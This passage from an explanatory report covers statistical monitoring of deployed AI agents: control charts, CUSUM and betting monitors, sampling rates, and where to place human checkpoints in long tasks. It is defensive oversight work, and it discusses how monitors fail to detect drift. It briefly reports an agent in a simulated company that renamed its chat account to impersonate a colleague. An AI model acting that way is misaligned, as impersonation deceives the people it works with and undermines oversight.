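A team can restart the count for a new model version only if it knows the model has changed. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists other changes that can alter how a deployed system behaves, including new tools, new users and new documents to retrieve, and some of these happen unannounced. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model and a different answer isn't always worse, but a user would have had no warning of the change.

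The error rate can also rise while the agent stays the same. If the insurer's agent makes errors on 0.5% of routine claims and 8% of disputed ones, a storm that increases the share of disputed claims from 20% to 40% raises the overall error rate from 2% to 3.5%. A new company rule on what a summary must contain can also raise the rate, because outputs that would have passed before now count as defects.

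In the examples below, the agent's error rate is normally 1% and then jumps to 5%. The reviewer reads a random 10% of the summaries, which is 20 a day.

### Daily percentages and gaps between defects

Shewhart's control chart has a version for error percentages, called a p-chart. It plots the share of defective outputs in each day's sample and signals when that share goes outside its limits. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives the usual limits as

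*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the long-run average and *n* is the sample size. For 20 reviews and an average of 1%, the upper limit is 7.7%. One defect in 20 is 5% and two are 10%, so the chart signals on any day with two or more defects. The lower limit is below zero, so the chart can never signal an improvement.

When the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, the share of days on which the reviewer finds no defects falls from 82% to 36%, so many days look the same as before. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives a similar example from small hospitals. If the chance of a failure is 1.25%, 92% of samples of seven patients contain no failure, and 84% contain none after the odds of failure double.

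The p-chart is also hard to adjust, because there is no setting between two defects and three. At an error rate of 1%, the two-defect rule gives a false alarm about every 59 working days. Requiring three defects reduces false alarms to about one in 1,000 days, but the chart then takes 13 days on average to signal a rise to 5%. Because the chart uses only one day's results at a time, one defect every day for two weeks would not set it off, although that is a 5% error rate.

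Hospitals often chart the gap between rare events instead. *How to Display Results for Rare Events* (Walberg and Brustad, 2019) plots the number of operations between serious infections at a Norwegian hospital trust. The insurer would plot one point per defect, showing the number of reviews since the previous one. The average gap is 100 reviews at an error rate of 1% and 20 at 5%, so short gaps may mean the rate has risen. Charting gaps avoids a long row of zeros, but a rule applied to one gap at a time still makes no use of earlier gaps.

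### The cumulative-sum chart

The cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines the evidence from many reviews. Each reviewed output gets a score, equal to the logarithm of how much more likely its result is at the bad error rate than at the normal one. For a rise from 1% to 5%, the scores are

- ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61 for a defect, and
- ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041 for a sound output.

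The reviewer adds each score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the reviewer resets it to zero so that a long good record can't hide a later decline. The chart signals when the total reaches a threshold *h*.

About 39 sound outputs cancel out one defect. With a threshold of 4.6, the chart signals after three defects with at most five sound outputs among them, four defects with at most 44, or five with at most 83.

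At an error rate of 1%, the total falls by an average of 0.025 per review and keeps returning to zero. At 5%, it rises by an average of

0.05 × 1.61 − 0.95 × 0.041 ≈ 0.041.

Reaching 4.6 therefore takes roughly 110 reviews. An exact calculation gives 103, because the reset removes some of the early losses.

The average run length is the mean number of reviewed outputs before a chart signals. It should be long while nothing has changed and short once the error rate has risen. The rules compare as follows:

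| Rule | Average run length at 1% | Average run length at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Two defects in a day's 20 reviews | 1,190 | 76 |
| Three defects in a day's 20 reviews | 19,900 | 265 |
| A defect within two reviews of the last one | 5,030 | 205 |
| CUSUM, threshold 2.3 | 570 | 48 |
| CUSUM, threshold 4.6 | 6,900 | 103 |

The CUSUM with a threshold of 4.6 signals twice as fast as the gap rule and gives fewer false alarms. The p-chart with the two-defect rule is quicker, but it gives almost six times as many false alarms.

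CUSUMs for pass-or-fail results are well established in medicine. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), Reynolds and Stoumbos worked out how to choose the threshold, and the first major use outside factories was to monitor surgeons' death rates. *Severe head injury in children* uses a threshold of 4.6 for deaths in intensive care and interprets it as a 1% chance of error. That interpretation is right for a single test that ends with a verdict, but a chart that resets at zero and runs indefinitely will eventually give a false alarm, so the average run length describes its false alarms better.

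### Could any other rule be faster?

In 1971, Gary Lorden looked for the rule that detects a change with the shortest delay among rules that keep false alarms equally rare. He measured each rule's average delay in the worst case, when the moment of change and the results before it are least favourable to detection. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of Lorden's work, this was the first theory of change detection to address the worst case. Lorden proved that, as the permitted false alarms become rarer, no rule can do appreciably better than the CUSUM.

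George Moustakides strengthened this in 1986. He showed that the CUSUM, with a small change to the reset, is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure at any permitted rate of false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the approximate shortest possible delay as

|ln α| / *D*,

where α is the permitted number of false alarms per review and *D* is the average gain in score after the change. Here *D* is 0.041. For a rise from 1% to only 2%, it is 0.0039, so noticing a doubling of the error rate takes roughly ten times as many reviews as noticing a fivefold rise.

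These results assume that the team knows both error rates and that outputs are independent. The total on the chart designed to detect a rise to 5% increases on average only when the error rate is above 2.5%. If the rate rises to 2%, the total still tends to fall, and the chart signals only after a chance cluster of defects, which takes about 730 reviews. A chart designed to detect a rise to 2%, with equally rare false alarms, would still need nearly 600 reviews.

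A wrong estimate of the normal error rate does more damage. If the team assumes a normal rate of 1% but the agent's is 1.5%, the average number of reviews before a false alarm falls from 6,900 to about 1,700. The team can't reliably distinguish 1% from 1.5% with a few hundred past reviews, so a new agent's first alarms may only mean that the team set the baseline too low.

### How many outputs to sample

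The chart needs about 110 reviews to detect a rise in the error rate to 5%. If the reviewer reads 10% of summaries, that takes about 1,100 summaries, or five and a half days. About 990 of those go out unread, and with the error rate four percentage points higher, about 40 more errors than usual escape review. Reading 20% halves the wait and cuts the extra escaped errors to about 18.

To choose the sampling fraction, the team has to weigh these escapes against the review cost. At 600 minutes per escape, an error rate of 1% is exactly break-even, so the insurer could review everything at no net cost. Suppose instead that an escape costs 300 minutes. The break-even rate is then 2%, and each review takes 6 minutes but prevents only 3 minutes of trouble while the agent is working normally. Suppose also that the error rate jumps to 5% once in every 20,000 outputs, or 100 working days, and that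 the team fixes the agent as soon as the chart signals. The totals for 20,000 outputs are:

| Sampling fraction | Outputs until a signal | Extra escapes | Hours lost to extra escapes | Net hours of review | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,200 | 84 | 418 | 50 | 468 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 40 | 198 | 100 | 298 |
| 15% | 730 | 25 | 125 | 150 | 275 |
| 20% | 550 | 18 | 88 | 200 | 288 |
| 30% | 370 | 10 | 51 | 300 | 351 |

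In general, if the chart needs *n* reviews and the error rate rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁ once in every *M* outputs, the best fraction is

*f* = √[*n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*L* / (*M*(*k* − *p*₀*L*))].

This gives 14.8% for the insurer. The exact figure matters little, since any fraction from 10% to 20% keeps the total within about 8% of its minimum. If rises in the error rate become four times as frequent, the best fraction only doubles, because it grows with the square root of their frequency.

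The approach goes back to Acheson Duncan, who in 1956 published the first cost model for a control chart. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) explains that such a model finds the sample size, sampling interval and limits with the lowest expected cost per hour. Duncan divided time into cycles, each containing a period of normal work and a period after something goes wrong. *Markov Chain-based Cost-Optimal Control Charts for Healthcare Data* (2019) notes that his framework is still popular and warns that the chosen settings may be wrong if the model is unrealistic. For agents, the least reliable input is probably *M*, because few teams have recorded enough shifts to know how often they happen.

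A full model also includes the time spent investigating false alarms, which affects the choice of threshold. At a sampling fraction of 10%, lowering the insurer's threshold from 4.6 to 2.3 prevents about 20 escapes and saves about 100 hours each time the error rate rises, but adds about three false alarms per 20,000 outputs. The lower threshold is better if investigating a false alarm takes less than about 30 hours, which seems likely for an agent that writes claim summaries.

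The fraction reviewed can also vary. In *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012) used earlier results to decide when to take the next observation. In their numerical tests, this worked significantly better than tossing a coin to decide whether to take each observation, when both methods made the same average amount of observation before a change. Continuous sampling plans do a crude version of this when they return to full review after a defect.

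### Monitoring by betting

A team that runs an ordinary significance test on its results every day will eventually find a "significant" rise by chance. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this on scores from an AI judge, a model that grades another system's outputs. A test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation over a moving window, gave a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

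Treating each review as a bet limits the chance of a false alarm, however often the team checks the results. Suppose the team starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on each reviewed output that the error rate is above 1%. A defect multiplies the money by 5, and a sound output multiplies it by about 0.96. If the error rate is 1%, the expected multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. The chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is then at most 1%, even if the bets continue forever. The logarithms of the two multipliers, 1.61 and −0.041, are the CUSUM scores, so the logarithm of the money is the CUSUM total without the reset.

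The guarantee is stronger than a long average run length, but it can greatly delay detection. Over 500 reviews at an error rate of 1%, the logarithm of the bettor's money falls by about 12 on average. If the rate then rises to 5%, the bettor must first recover this loss and needs about 410 reviews to reach 100 units, while the CUSUM needs about 110 to detect the rise. A bettor who stakes less while losing would lose less money but would also gain more slowly at first.

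*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise called an e-detector, which starts a new bet at every output. It tracks either the most successful bet or the total across all bets. Setting the threshold at 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α when nothing has changed, but no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm.

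This guarantee also delays detection somewhat, because it holds even if the error rate varies from output to output, as long as each output's chance of error, given the results so far, never exceeds 1%. To be certain of an average run length of 6,900, the insurer would need a threshold of 6,900 units. The monitor would then take about 200 reviews to signal a rise to 5%, about twice as many as the CUSUM with an exactly calculated threshold.

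In Li's experiments, the betting monitor detected an artificial change in the judge's scores after a median of 120 outputs, compared with 295 for Page-Hinkley, a standard detector. Page-Hinkley also missed most cases of a subtler, real change. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) shows that Page-Hinkley is mathematically the same chart as Page's CUSUM. However, the insurer's CUSUM is assumed to be set up with the size of the shift known in advance, while Li set Page-Hinkley's threshold from streams without a change and so did not use that information.

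### What happened in tests on AI systems

Xie suggests scoring each completed interaction, for example on correctness or safety, and charting the scores over time. If the chart triggers an alarm, the team might audit the system, send more work to people or switch off a feature. Xie reports no experiments, but several other studies from 2026 do.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used a monitor based on CUSUMs to detect failures during a run. The monitor tracked signals that need no reviewer, such as the content of each step, the tools the agent called and the model's uncertainty about its own words. Dubey collected 2,823 runs from three agent frameworks and four models, and trained the monitor only on successful runs.

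The monitor detected between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the dataset, but no more than 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. It also failed when Dubey moved it from one model to another. A monitor set up on Qwen 2.5 had an AUROC of 0.527 on Llama 3.1 and gave a false alarm on 75% of healthy runs. AUROC is the chance that the monitor rates a failed run as more suspicious than a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Recalibrating the monitor on Llama raised its AUROC to 0.885. A new model version could therefore make the monitor useless when the team needs it most.

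Simple checks did better where they applied. On the same runs, Dubey recalculated each stated total from the results the agent's tools returned. This caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and gave false alarms on 17%. Such a check works only when the answer can be recalculated, which is often impossible for a claim summary.

CUSUM rules developed on one model can fail to detect a fall in another model's accuracy promptly. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) developed CUSUM rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models in 100-turn conversations. In 18 conversations per model, the questions became harder at a planned point. The rules detected the resulting fall in accuracy within 33 turns in 6 of the 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of the 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

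The rules failed partly because they averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages. They couldn't signal before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later version without this flaw detected 14 of 18 changes in Llama-3 70B, but also signalled in 3 of 12 conversations where the difficulty stayed the same.

Short records also make a rise in errors harder to detect. In Şenol's simulations, a single conversation was enough to detect only a fall in accuracy of about 50 percentage points or more. Combining six conversations lowered this threshold to 20 points, and combining 18 lowered it to 10. A team with several similar agents can detect a shared fault sooner by combining their results, but a fault in only one agent is then harder to find. Li found a similar problem when quality fell mildly in a single topic. A monitor that combined all topics never detected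 the fall, but separate monitors for each topic did.

Real detectors can also be much slower than the theoretical minimum delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tries to detect where a model starts making things up within a single answer. The theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens (words or parts of words), but the best CUSUM took 11 to 13, counting only the cases it caught. The optimality results apply to scores calculated from the true probabilities, which are unknown for most AI outputs.

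### Can cheap signals replace reviews?

Most of these studies chart a signal a computer can calculate for every output. The insurer could do the same by having an AI model check each summary and charting the share it flags. This removes the wait for the reviewer's sample but helps only if the flags are accurate enough.

Suppose the checker flags half of the defective summaries and 5% of the sound ones. When the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, the share of flagged summaries rises only from 5.5% to 7.3%. A CUSUM of the flags with a threshold of 4.6 would need about 1,600 summaries to detect the rise, more than the 1,100 needed when a person reads 10% of the summaries. If the checker flags only 1% of sound summaries, the CUSUM would need about 480.

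A change in the checker can look like a change in the agent. If an update makes the second checker flag 3% of sound summaries instead of 1%, the share of summaries flagged rises from 1.5% to 3.5%, the same increase as when the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 5%.

A signal may even stay reassuring while the work gets worse. In Şenol's conversations with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% near the end. Şenol also had the model reply to each question three times. The similarity score for the text of the three replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so a chart designed to signal when this score fell would have missed the problem. Agreement between the final answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was lost.

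*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that writes appointment notes and might start leaving out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the AI judge's criteria don't cover such instructions, its scores will stay the same. The paper proposes that clinicians check a random sample of notes and that the hospital keep a CUSUM of how often they disagree with the judge. These checks would reveal errors that the judge's scores could not, but nobody has tested the proposal, and an alarm could mean a change in the judge, the note-writing system or the patients.

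Li's method can separate some of these explanations. It keeps 200 old outputs that people have rated and has the judge score one of them after every fifth new output. The old outputs and their ratings don't change, so a shift in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge. One betting monitor tracks the new work, and a second tracks the judge's scores on the old outputs.

Li tested this on streams of 1,200 scored chatbot answers, with a change after the 300th. When a newer model replaced the judge, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 trials, but with a median delay of about 500 outputs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 trials and wrongly to the system in the other 10. Accuracy depends heavily on the number of old outputs. In a test with an artificial change to the judge, the method wrongly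 attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 trials when it used only 50 old outputs and checked one in every 20 outputs.

The arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every output. It detected a real decline in the system in only 41 of 60 trials. Li also assumes that the human ratings remain valid, so a change in the owner's standards would require new ratings.

Labels from an AI model can also make a small number of human reviews more useful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many AI labels, and uses the human labels to correct for errors in the AI ones. In a question-answering test, the error risk passed its limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for human labels alone, which shortened the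 delay by only about an eighth.

After any alarm, the first step is to check whether the rise is real. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* tracked newborn babies with low health scores and advises checking the data before looking for other causes. The chart signalled a rise that later proved real, with 27 cases in a year, ten more than expected. The insurer would start by rereading the summaries behind the alarm and checking whether their defects share a template, a tool or a kind of claim.

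## Where in a long task should an agent stop to be checked?

Suppose the insurer has an agent move old claim files into a new database, a job of 400 steps. At step 130 the agent misreads a date format, and every later step relies on the mistake. If the only check comes at the end, the agent has to redo 271 steps. If it stops for review every 20 steps, the reviewer finds the mistake at step 140 and the agent redoes only 11, but the reviewer makes 20 checks instead of one.

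### A fault that stays hidden

Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan solved this problem in 1963 for a machine whose failure nobody notices until someone inspects it. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, restate the model. The machine starts at time 0 and fails at a random time *t*. Each inspection costs *k* and always finds a failure that has happened. A failed machine costs *r* per hour until the next inspection. If the failure comes after the *n*th inspection and before the next one, at time *t*ₙ₊₁, the total cost is

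*k*(*n* + 1) + *r*(*t*ₙ₊₁ − *t*).

The best schedule has the lowest average total over all the times at which the machine might fail.

That schedule depends on the failure rate, the chance that a machine still working now will fail in the next hour. Inspections should be evenly spaced if the rate is constant, get closer together if it rises, and get further apart if it falls. In Kaio and Osaki's example, the rate rises, the machine lasts 200 hours on average, and an inspection costs as much as 20 hours of hidden failure. The best schedule has the first inspection at 123 hours and the next four after gaps of 77, 70, 67 and 65 hours. The best schedule with equal gaps, about 88 hours each, costs roughly 5% more.

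Finding the exact schedule takes trial and error, because each inspection time depends on the ones before it and the first is a guess. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* avoids this by treating inspections as so frequent that only their number per hour matters. In Kaio and Osaki's version, the gap at any moment should be about

√(2*k*/(*r* × failure rate)).

In their example, this shortcut costs less than 0.5% more than the exact schedule.

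It isn't clear whether an agent's fault rate usually rises or falls during a task. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the median fault came 18% of the way through. If faults are rare and equally likely at every step, the median should be near the middle, so this could mean that the rate falls and the early steps need the most checking. But a constant rate of nearly four faults per run would also put the median first fault at 18%. Without better evidence, a constant rate is a reasonable starting assumption.

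### The square-root rule

With a constant rate, the best interval follows from a short calculation. Here *p* is the error rate per step and *r* is the cost of redoing one step. If the agent stops every *T* steps, checkpoints cost *k*/*T* per step. A fault is equally likely anywhere in the interval, so on average the agent has built on it for about half the interval and must redo *T*/2 steps. The cost per step is therefore about

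*k*/*T* + *prT*/2.

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*k*/(*pr*)).

Suppose a checkpoint takes 2 minutes, redoing a step takes 1 minute, and 1% of steps go wrong. The best interval is √(4/0.01), or 20 steps. If only 0.01% of steps go wrong, it is 200 steps. For the 400-step job at the 1% error rate, the approximate totals are:

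| Steps between checks | Minutes checking | Minutes redoing work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| 10 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 40 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

An interval half or twice the best one adds only 25% to the total, so a rough estimate of *p* is good enough.

At the best interval, checking and redoing take equal time. A team can therefore correct its interval without estimating *p*, by multiplying the current interval by the square root of the ratio of checking time to redoing time. If last month's checks took ten hours and the repeated work took two and a half, the interval should double.

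*k* should include only the part of a check's time that doesn't depend on the length of the interval. Suppose a reviewer needs 2 minutes to get back into the task and then 15 seconds to read each step since the last check. The reading adds 15 seconds per step however often the agent stops, so the best interval is still 20 steps. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that if there were no fixed part, the agent should stop after every step. A short note from the agent on what it has done and what it plans next shortens the fixed part, which makes frequent checks much more practical.

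### If all the work since the last check must be redone

The rule assumes that the reviewer can find the step where the fault began and keep the work before it. Sometimes a check reveals only that the result is wrong, and the agent has to redo the whole interval. The expected repeated work then doubles to *prT* per step, and the best interval becomes √(*k*/(*pr*)):

| | 1% of steps go wrong | 0.01% of steps go wrong |
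|---|---|---|
| Redo from the fault onwards | Check every 20 steps | Check every 200 steps |
| Redo everything since the last check | Check every 14 steps | Check every 141 steps |

Even with the shorter interval, the total cost is about 41% higher. That is a good reason to save a copy of the work after every step, as programmers do with version control. The reviewer can then restore the last sound copy instead of the last one a person checked.

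Zhao and colleagues derive an exact formula for redoing everything, which also counts repeated work that goes wrong again. In the example, it gives 13 steps instead of 14. They tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations, each using the previous result, on numbers of up to 16 digits. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong. A program that never missed an error checked each segment, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. They correctly predicted that checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, would give the lowest total.

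This is good evidence for the formula, but the conditions were favourable because the checker was perfect and each check had a fixed cost. The error rate also varied sharply from one point in the chains to another, but a proof by Zhao and colleagues limits how much this can affect the expected cost. If each step's chance of going wrong always stays between two limits, whatever happened before, the expected cost lies between the formula's results for those limits.

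### Young's rule for saving a computer's work

The square-root rule is best known in computing, where a "checkpoint" is a saved copy of a program's state that nobody reviews. If the computer crashes, the program restarts from the last copy. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, showed that the best time between copies is about

√(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

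This is the rule above with 1/*p* as the average time between failures and *r* equal to 1. Young applied it to an IBM computer that failed about once every 14.7 hours of running time and took 15 seconds to save its work. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used the formula for fifty years.

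The factor of 2 has a different explanation in Young's case. A crash is noticed at once, so the computer loses the sound work done since the last copy, which averages half an interval. An agent's fault stays hidden until the next check, so the agent loses the work it built on the mistake, which also averages half an interval.

Unlike a crash, a hidden fault may also already be in a saved copy. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied errors that corrupt data without stopping the program. They verify the data immediately before the last save in each cycle, so one saved copy is always known to be sound. When saving takes less time than verifying, as it usually does with an agent's work, they make several saves for each verification.

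Restarting from a sound copy doesn't help if the agent then makes the same mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake. Similarly, Young wrote that computer failures cluster because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. The reviewer at a checkpoint therefore has to correct the agent's instructions as well as its work.

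### When the steps differ

The square-root rule treats all steps alike. If some steps are riskier or slower to redo than others, a computer can work out the best checkpoints one by one. Toueg and Babaoğlu did this for computer programs in *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem* (1983). In *When Should Users Check?* (2026), Zhou, Roy and colleagues developed a version for AI agents that accounts for the time a person needs to find a mistake.

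They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning and inspected the steps in order until they found the first error. They then told the agent what to change and waited while it redid the rest. The model gives each part of this process a time:

- Confirm (*C*): look at the current result and decide whether it is right.
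- Diagnose (*D*): inspect one earlier step while looking for the first error.
- Correct (*F*): tell the agent how to fix the error.
- Redo (*R*): wait while the agent repeats one step.

After each step, the work is either correct or incorrect. It becomes incorrect when the agent makes an error, and stays incorrect until the user finds the error. The user learns whether the work is correct only by checking. After each step, the system either lets the agent continue or asks the user to check.

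Let *V*(*i*) be the shortest expected time still needed once the user has verified everything up to step *i*. If the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*)*D* + *F* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*R* + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. If there is no error, the user confirms the result and the task continues from step *j*. If the first error is at step *m*, the user inspects *m* − *i* steps, corrects the error and waits for the agent to redo steps *m* to *j*. Only the work before step *m* then counts as verified, because the repeated steps may also be wrong.

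*V*(*i*) is the smallest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all possible next checks. Nothing remains after the last step has been verified, so the calculation starts there and works backwards, a method called dynamic programming. The correction time *F* doesn't affect where the checks go, because someone has to correct every error no matter when it is found.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, which succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time, say a minute. The best first check is after step 2. If both steps are right, the next check is at the end. If step 1 is right but step 2 is wrong, the agent redoes step 2 and stops again after step 3. Solving the equation for this plan and the two simplest alternatives gives:

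| When the user checks | Expected minutes |
|---|---|
| Only after step 5 | 9.7 |
| After every step | 9.0 |
| After steps 2 and 5, with a check after step 3 if step 2 was wrong | 7.5 |

These times exclude the agent's first attempt at the steps and any corrections. The best plan puts a check right after the two riskiest steps and lets the agent do the three safer ones without stopping.

### An experiment with 48 people

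Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's checkpoints with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. The agents were recordings with fixed timing and planted errors, so the two conditions differed only in when people checked.

Intermediate checks cut the average time per task from 264.7 seconds to 228.9, or 13.5%. The saving was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for the game. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Afterwards, 81% of participants said they preferred intermediate checks.

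The average saving is probably too high for ordinary use, because all 144 pairs of trials behind it contained an error. At the step accuracies Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and intermediate checks can only slow those runs down. On the other hand, they spread the errors over early, middle and late positions. In real runs the first error would come early more often, and checks help most with early errors.

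The study also doesn't show that the exact position of the checks matters much, because participants never tried another plan with intermediate checks. In separate simulations, Zhou and colleagues placed checks at random and varied their number. The model's plan was only slightly faster than the best random plan, which used the same number of checks on average. When steps are about equally risky, as in each of these tasks, a team gets most of the benefit from choosing a sensible number of checks.

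### How accurate each step has to be

The experiment used an assumed accuracy of 87.5% per step in shopping, 91% in image editing and 93% in Overcooked. These figures are for agents of 2025. An agent that gets 90% of steps right completes about 35% of ten-step tasks without an error.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated the best number of checks for a 16-step image-editing task at different accuracies. When the agent gets 70% or fewer of the steps right, the user should check after nearly every step. The best number of checks drops quickly as accuracy rises above 80%, and at 99% it is a single check at the end.

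The square-root rule gives similar answers. In this task, confirming a result takes 10 seconds, redoing a step takes 10, and inspecting a step takes 3. On average, the user inspects about half the interval and the agent redoes the other half, so *r* is 3 + 10 = 13 seconds. The rule gives an interval of about 2 steps at 70% accuracy, 4 at 91% and 12 at 99%. In a 16-step task, an interval of 12 works out to closer to one check than two.

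Newer agents often make so few errors that one final check is enough for a task of this length. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 competition mathematics problems, each depending on the previous answer. With the full history available at every step, the model got all 16 right in 65 of 70 chains, an error rate of roughly 0.5% per problem. But the same model got 4.9% of the long arithmetic steps wrong, so a team should measure the error rate on its own kind of task rather than take it from a benchmark.

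### Hard steps and runs in trouble

Errors often cluster at a few hard steps. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task with a difficult middle. The agent got each of the first five steps right 90% of the time, each of the next four 75% of the time, and each of the last seven 95% of the time. The best plan puts more checks in the difficult part. Applying the square-root rule to each part separately gives a check about every four steps at the start, every two or three in the middle, and every five or six at the end.

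This requires the team to know which steps are hard. It can often tell from earlier runs, since the same web form or file conversion may cause trouble every time. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious estimate for each step and updating it as results come in.

Some runs also go worse than others for reasons nobody could predict, and a reviewer can then use the results of earlier checks to decide when to check again. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, tested this on 300 programming tasks, with a stronger AI model as the reviewer instead of a person. They first tried fixed intervals, and frequent checks helped mainly in runs that were going badly. Of the 155 tasks the agent had failed on its own, it solved 24% with a check every 3 steps but only 14% with a check every 15. Of the 145 tasks it had solved on its own, it solved at least 88% at every interval tested.

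Their system, Cadence, makes the first check after 5 steps. It adds 2 steps to the interval after each satisfactory check, up to a maximum of 20, and returns to 5 when the checker finds a serious problem and makes the agent redo the step. In a comparison where only the schedule differed, the results were:

| Schedule | Tasks solved | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 steps | 45.7% | 12.5 |
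| Every 5 steps | 42.0% | 8.0 |
| Every 7 steps | 33.3% | 5.1 |
| Adaptive, starting at 5 | 42.3% | 5.9 |

The agent solved about as many tasks with the adaptive schedule as with a check every 5 steps, and had 27% fewer checks. It solved slightly more with a check every 3 steps, but the difference could be due to chance. Gains of this size may not carry over to human reviewers or newer agents, because the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and the stronger checker gave it advice at every check, even when it was on track. It still makes sense for human reviewers to hold the next check sooner after a bad result.

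### Actions that can't be undone

The redo cost *r* assumes that the agent can fix a mistake by redoing the work. But redoing the work doesn't reverse a payment, an email or a file deletion. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account name back. Restoring an agent can also make things worse, since it may repeat a payment it has already made.

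For such an action, the team should compare the checkpoint cost *k* with the expected loss from an escape, as it would for a finished output. Suppose the agent is about to send a client a settlement offer, ten steps after the last check. At an error rate of 1% per step, the chance that something is already wrong is 9.6%. If a wrong offer would lose the team 600 minutes, the expected loss is 57 minutes, so a 2-minute check is worthwhile, and it would be even if the loss were only 21 minutes. The square-root rule would have let the agent continue for another ten steps before a check.

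The check has to come before the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message is too late for meaningful consent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agents, distinguishes two kinds of check that can prevent such harm. A reviewer can approve the whole plan before the agent starts, but only if the agent can write a complete plan in advance. Otherwise, the reviewer has to approve actions as they come up, without seeing what the agent will do later.

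Zhou and colleagues' model measures only time, and they suggest adding compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. This need not add many interruptions, since a 400-step job would have about three irreversible actions at the 0.8% share Anthropic found. A team can often reduce the number of checks by having the agent save its emails as drafts and send them together after one check.

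Compulsory checkpoints also change where the ordinary ones should go. Each one divides the task into stretches, and the team can plan the checks within each stretch separately. If the square-root rule gives an interval of 20 steps and the agent will send a letter after step 30, it is better to check after steps 15 and 30 than after steps 20 and 30. The number of checks is the same, but the expected repeated work is 10% lower.

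## How do missed defects and false alarms change the right review rate?

Real reviewers miss some defects and reject some sound work, but the rule for spacing checkpoints and most of the sampling plans assume they do neither. To account for both errors, the calculations need the detection probability *d* and the false alarm probability *a*, the chance that a reviewer rejects a sound output. Suppose the insurer's reviewer finds 60% of defects and wrongly flags 2% of sound summaries in six-minute reviews.

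### What the share of flagged outputs means

At an error rate of 1%, a thousand reviews then give about these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |

The share flagged is

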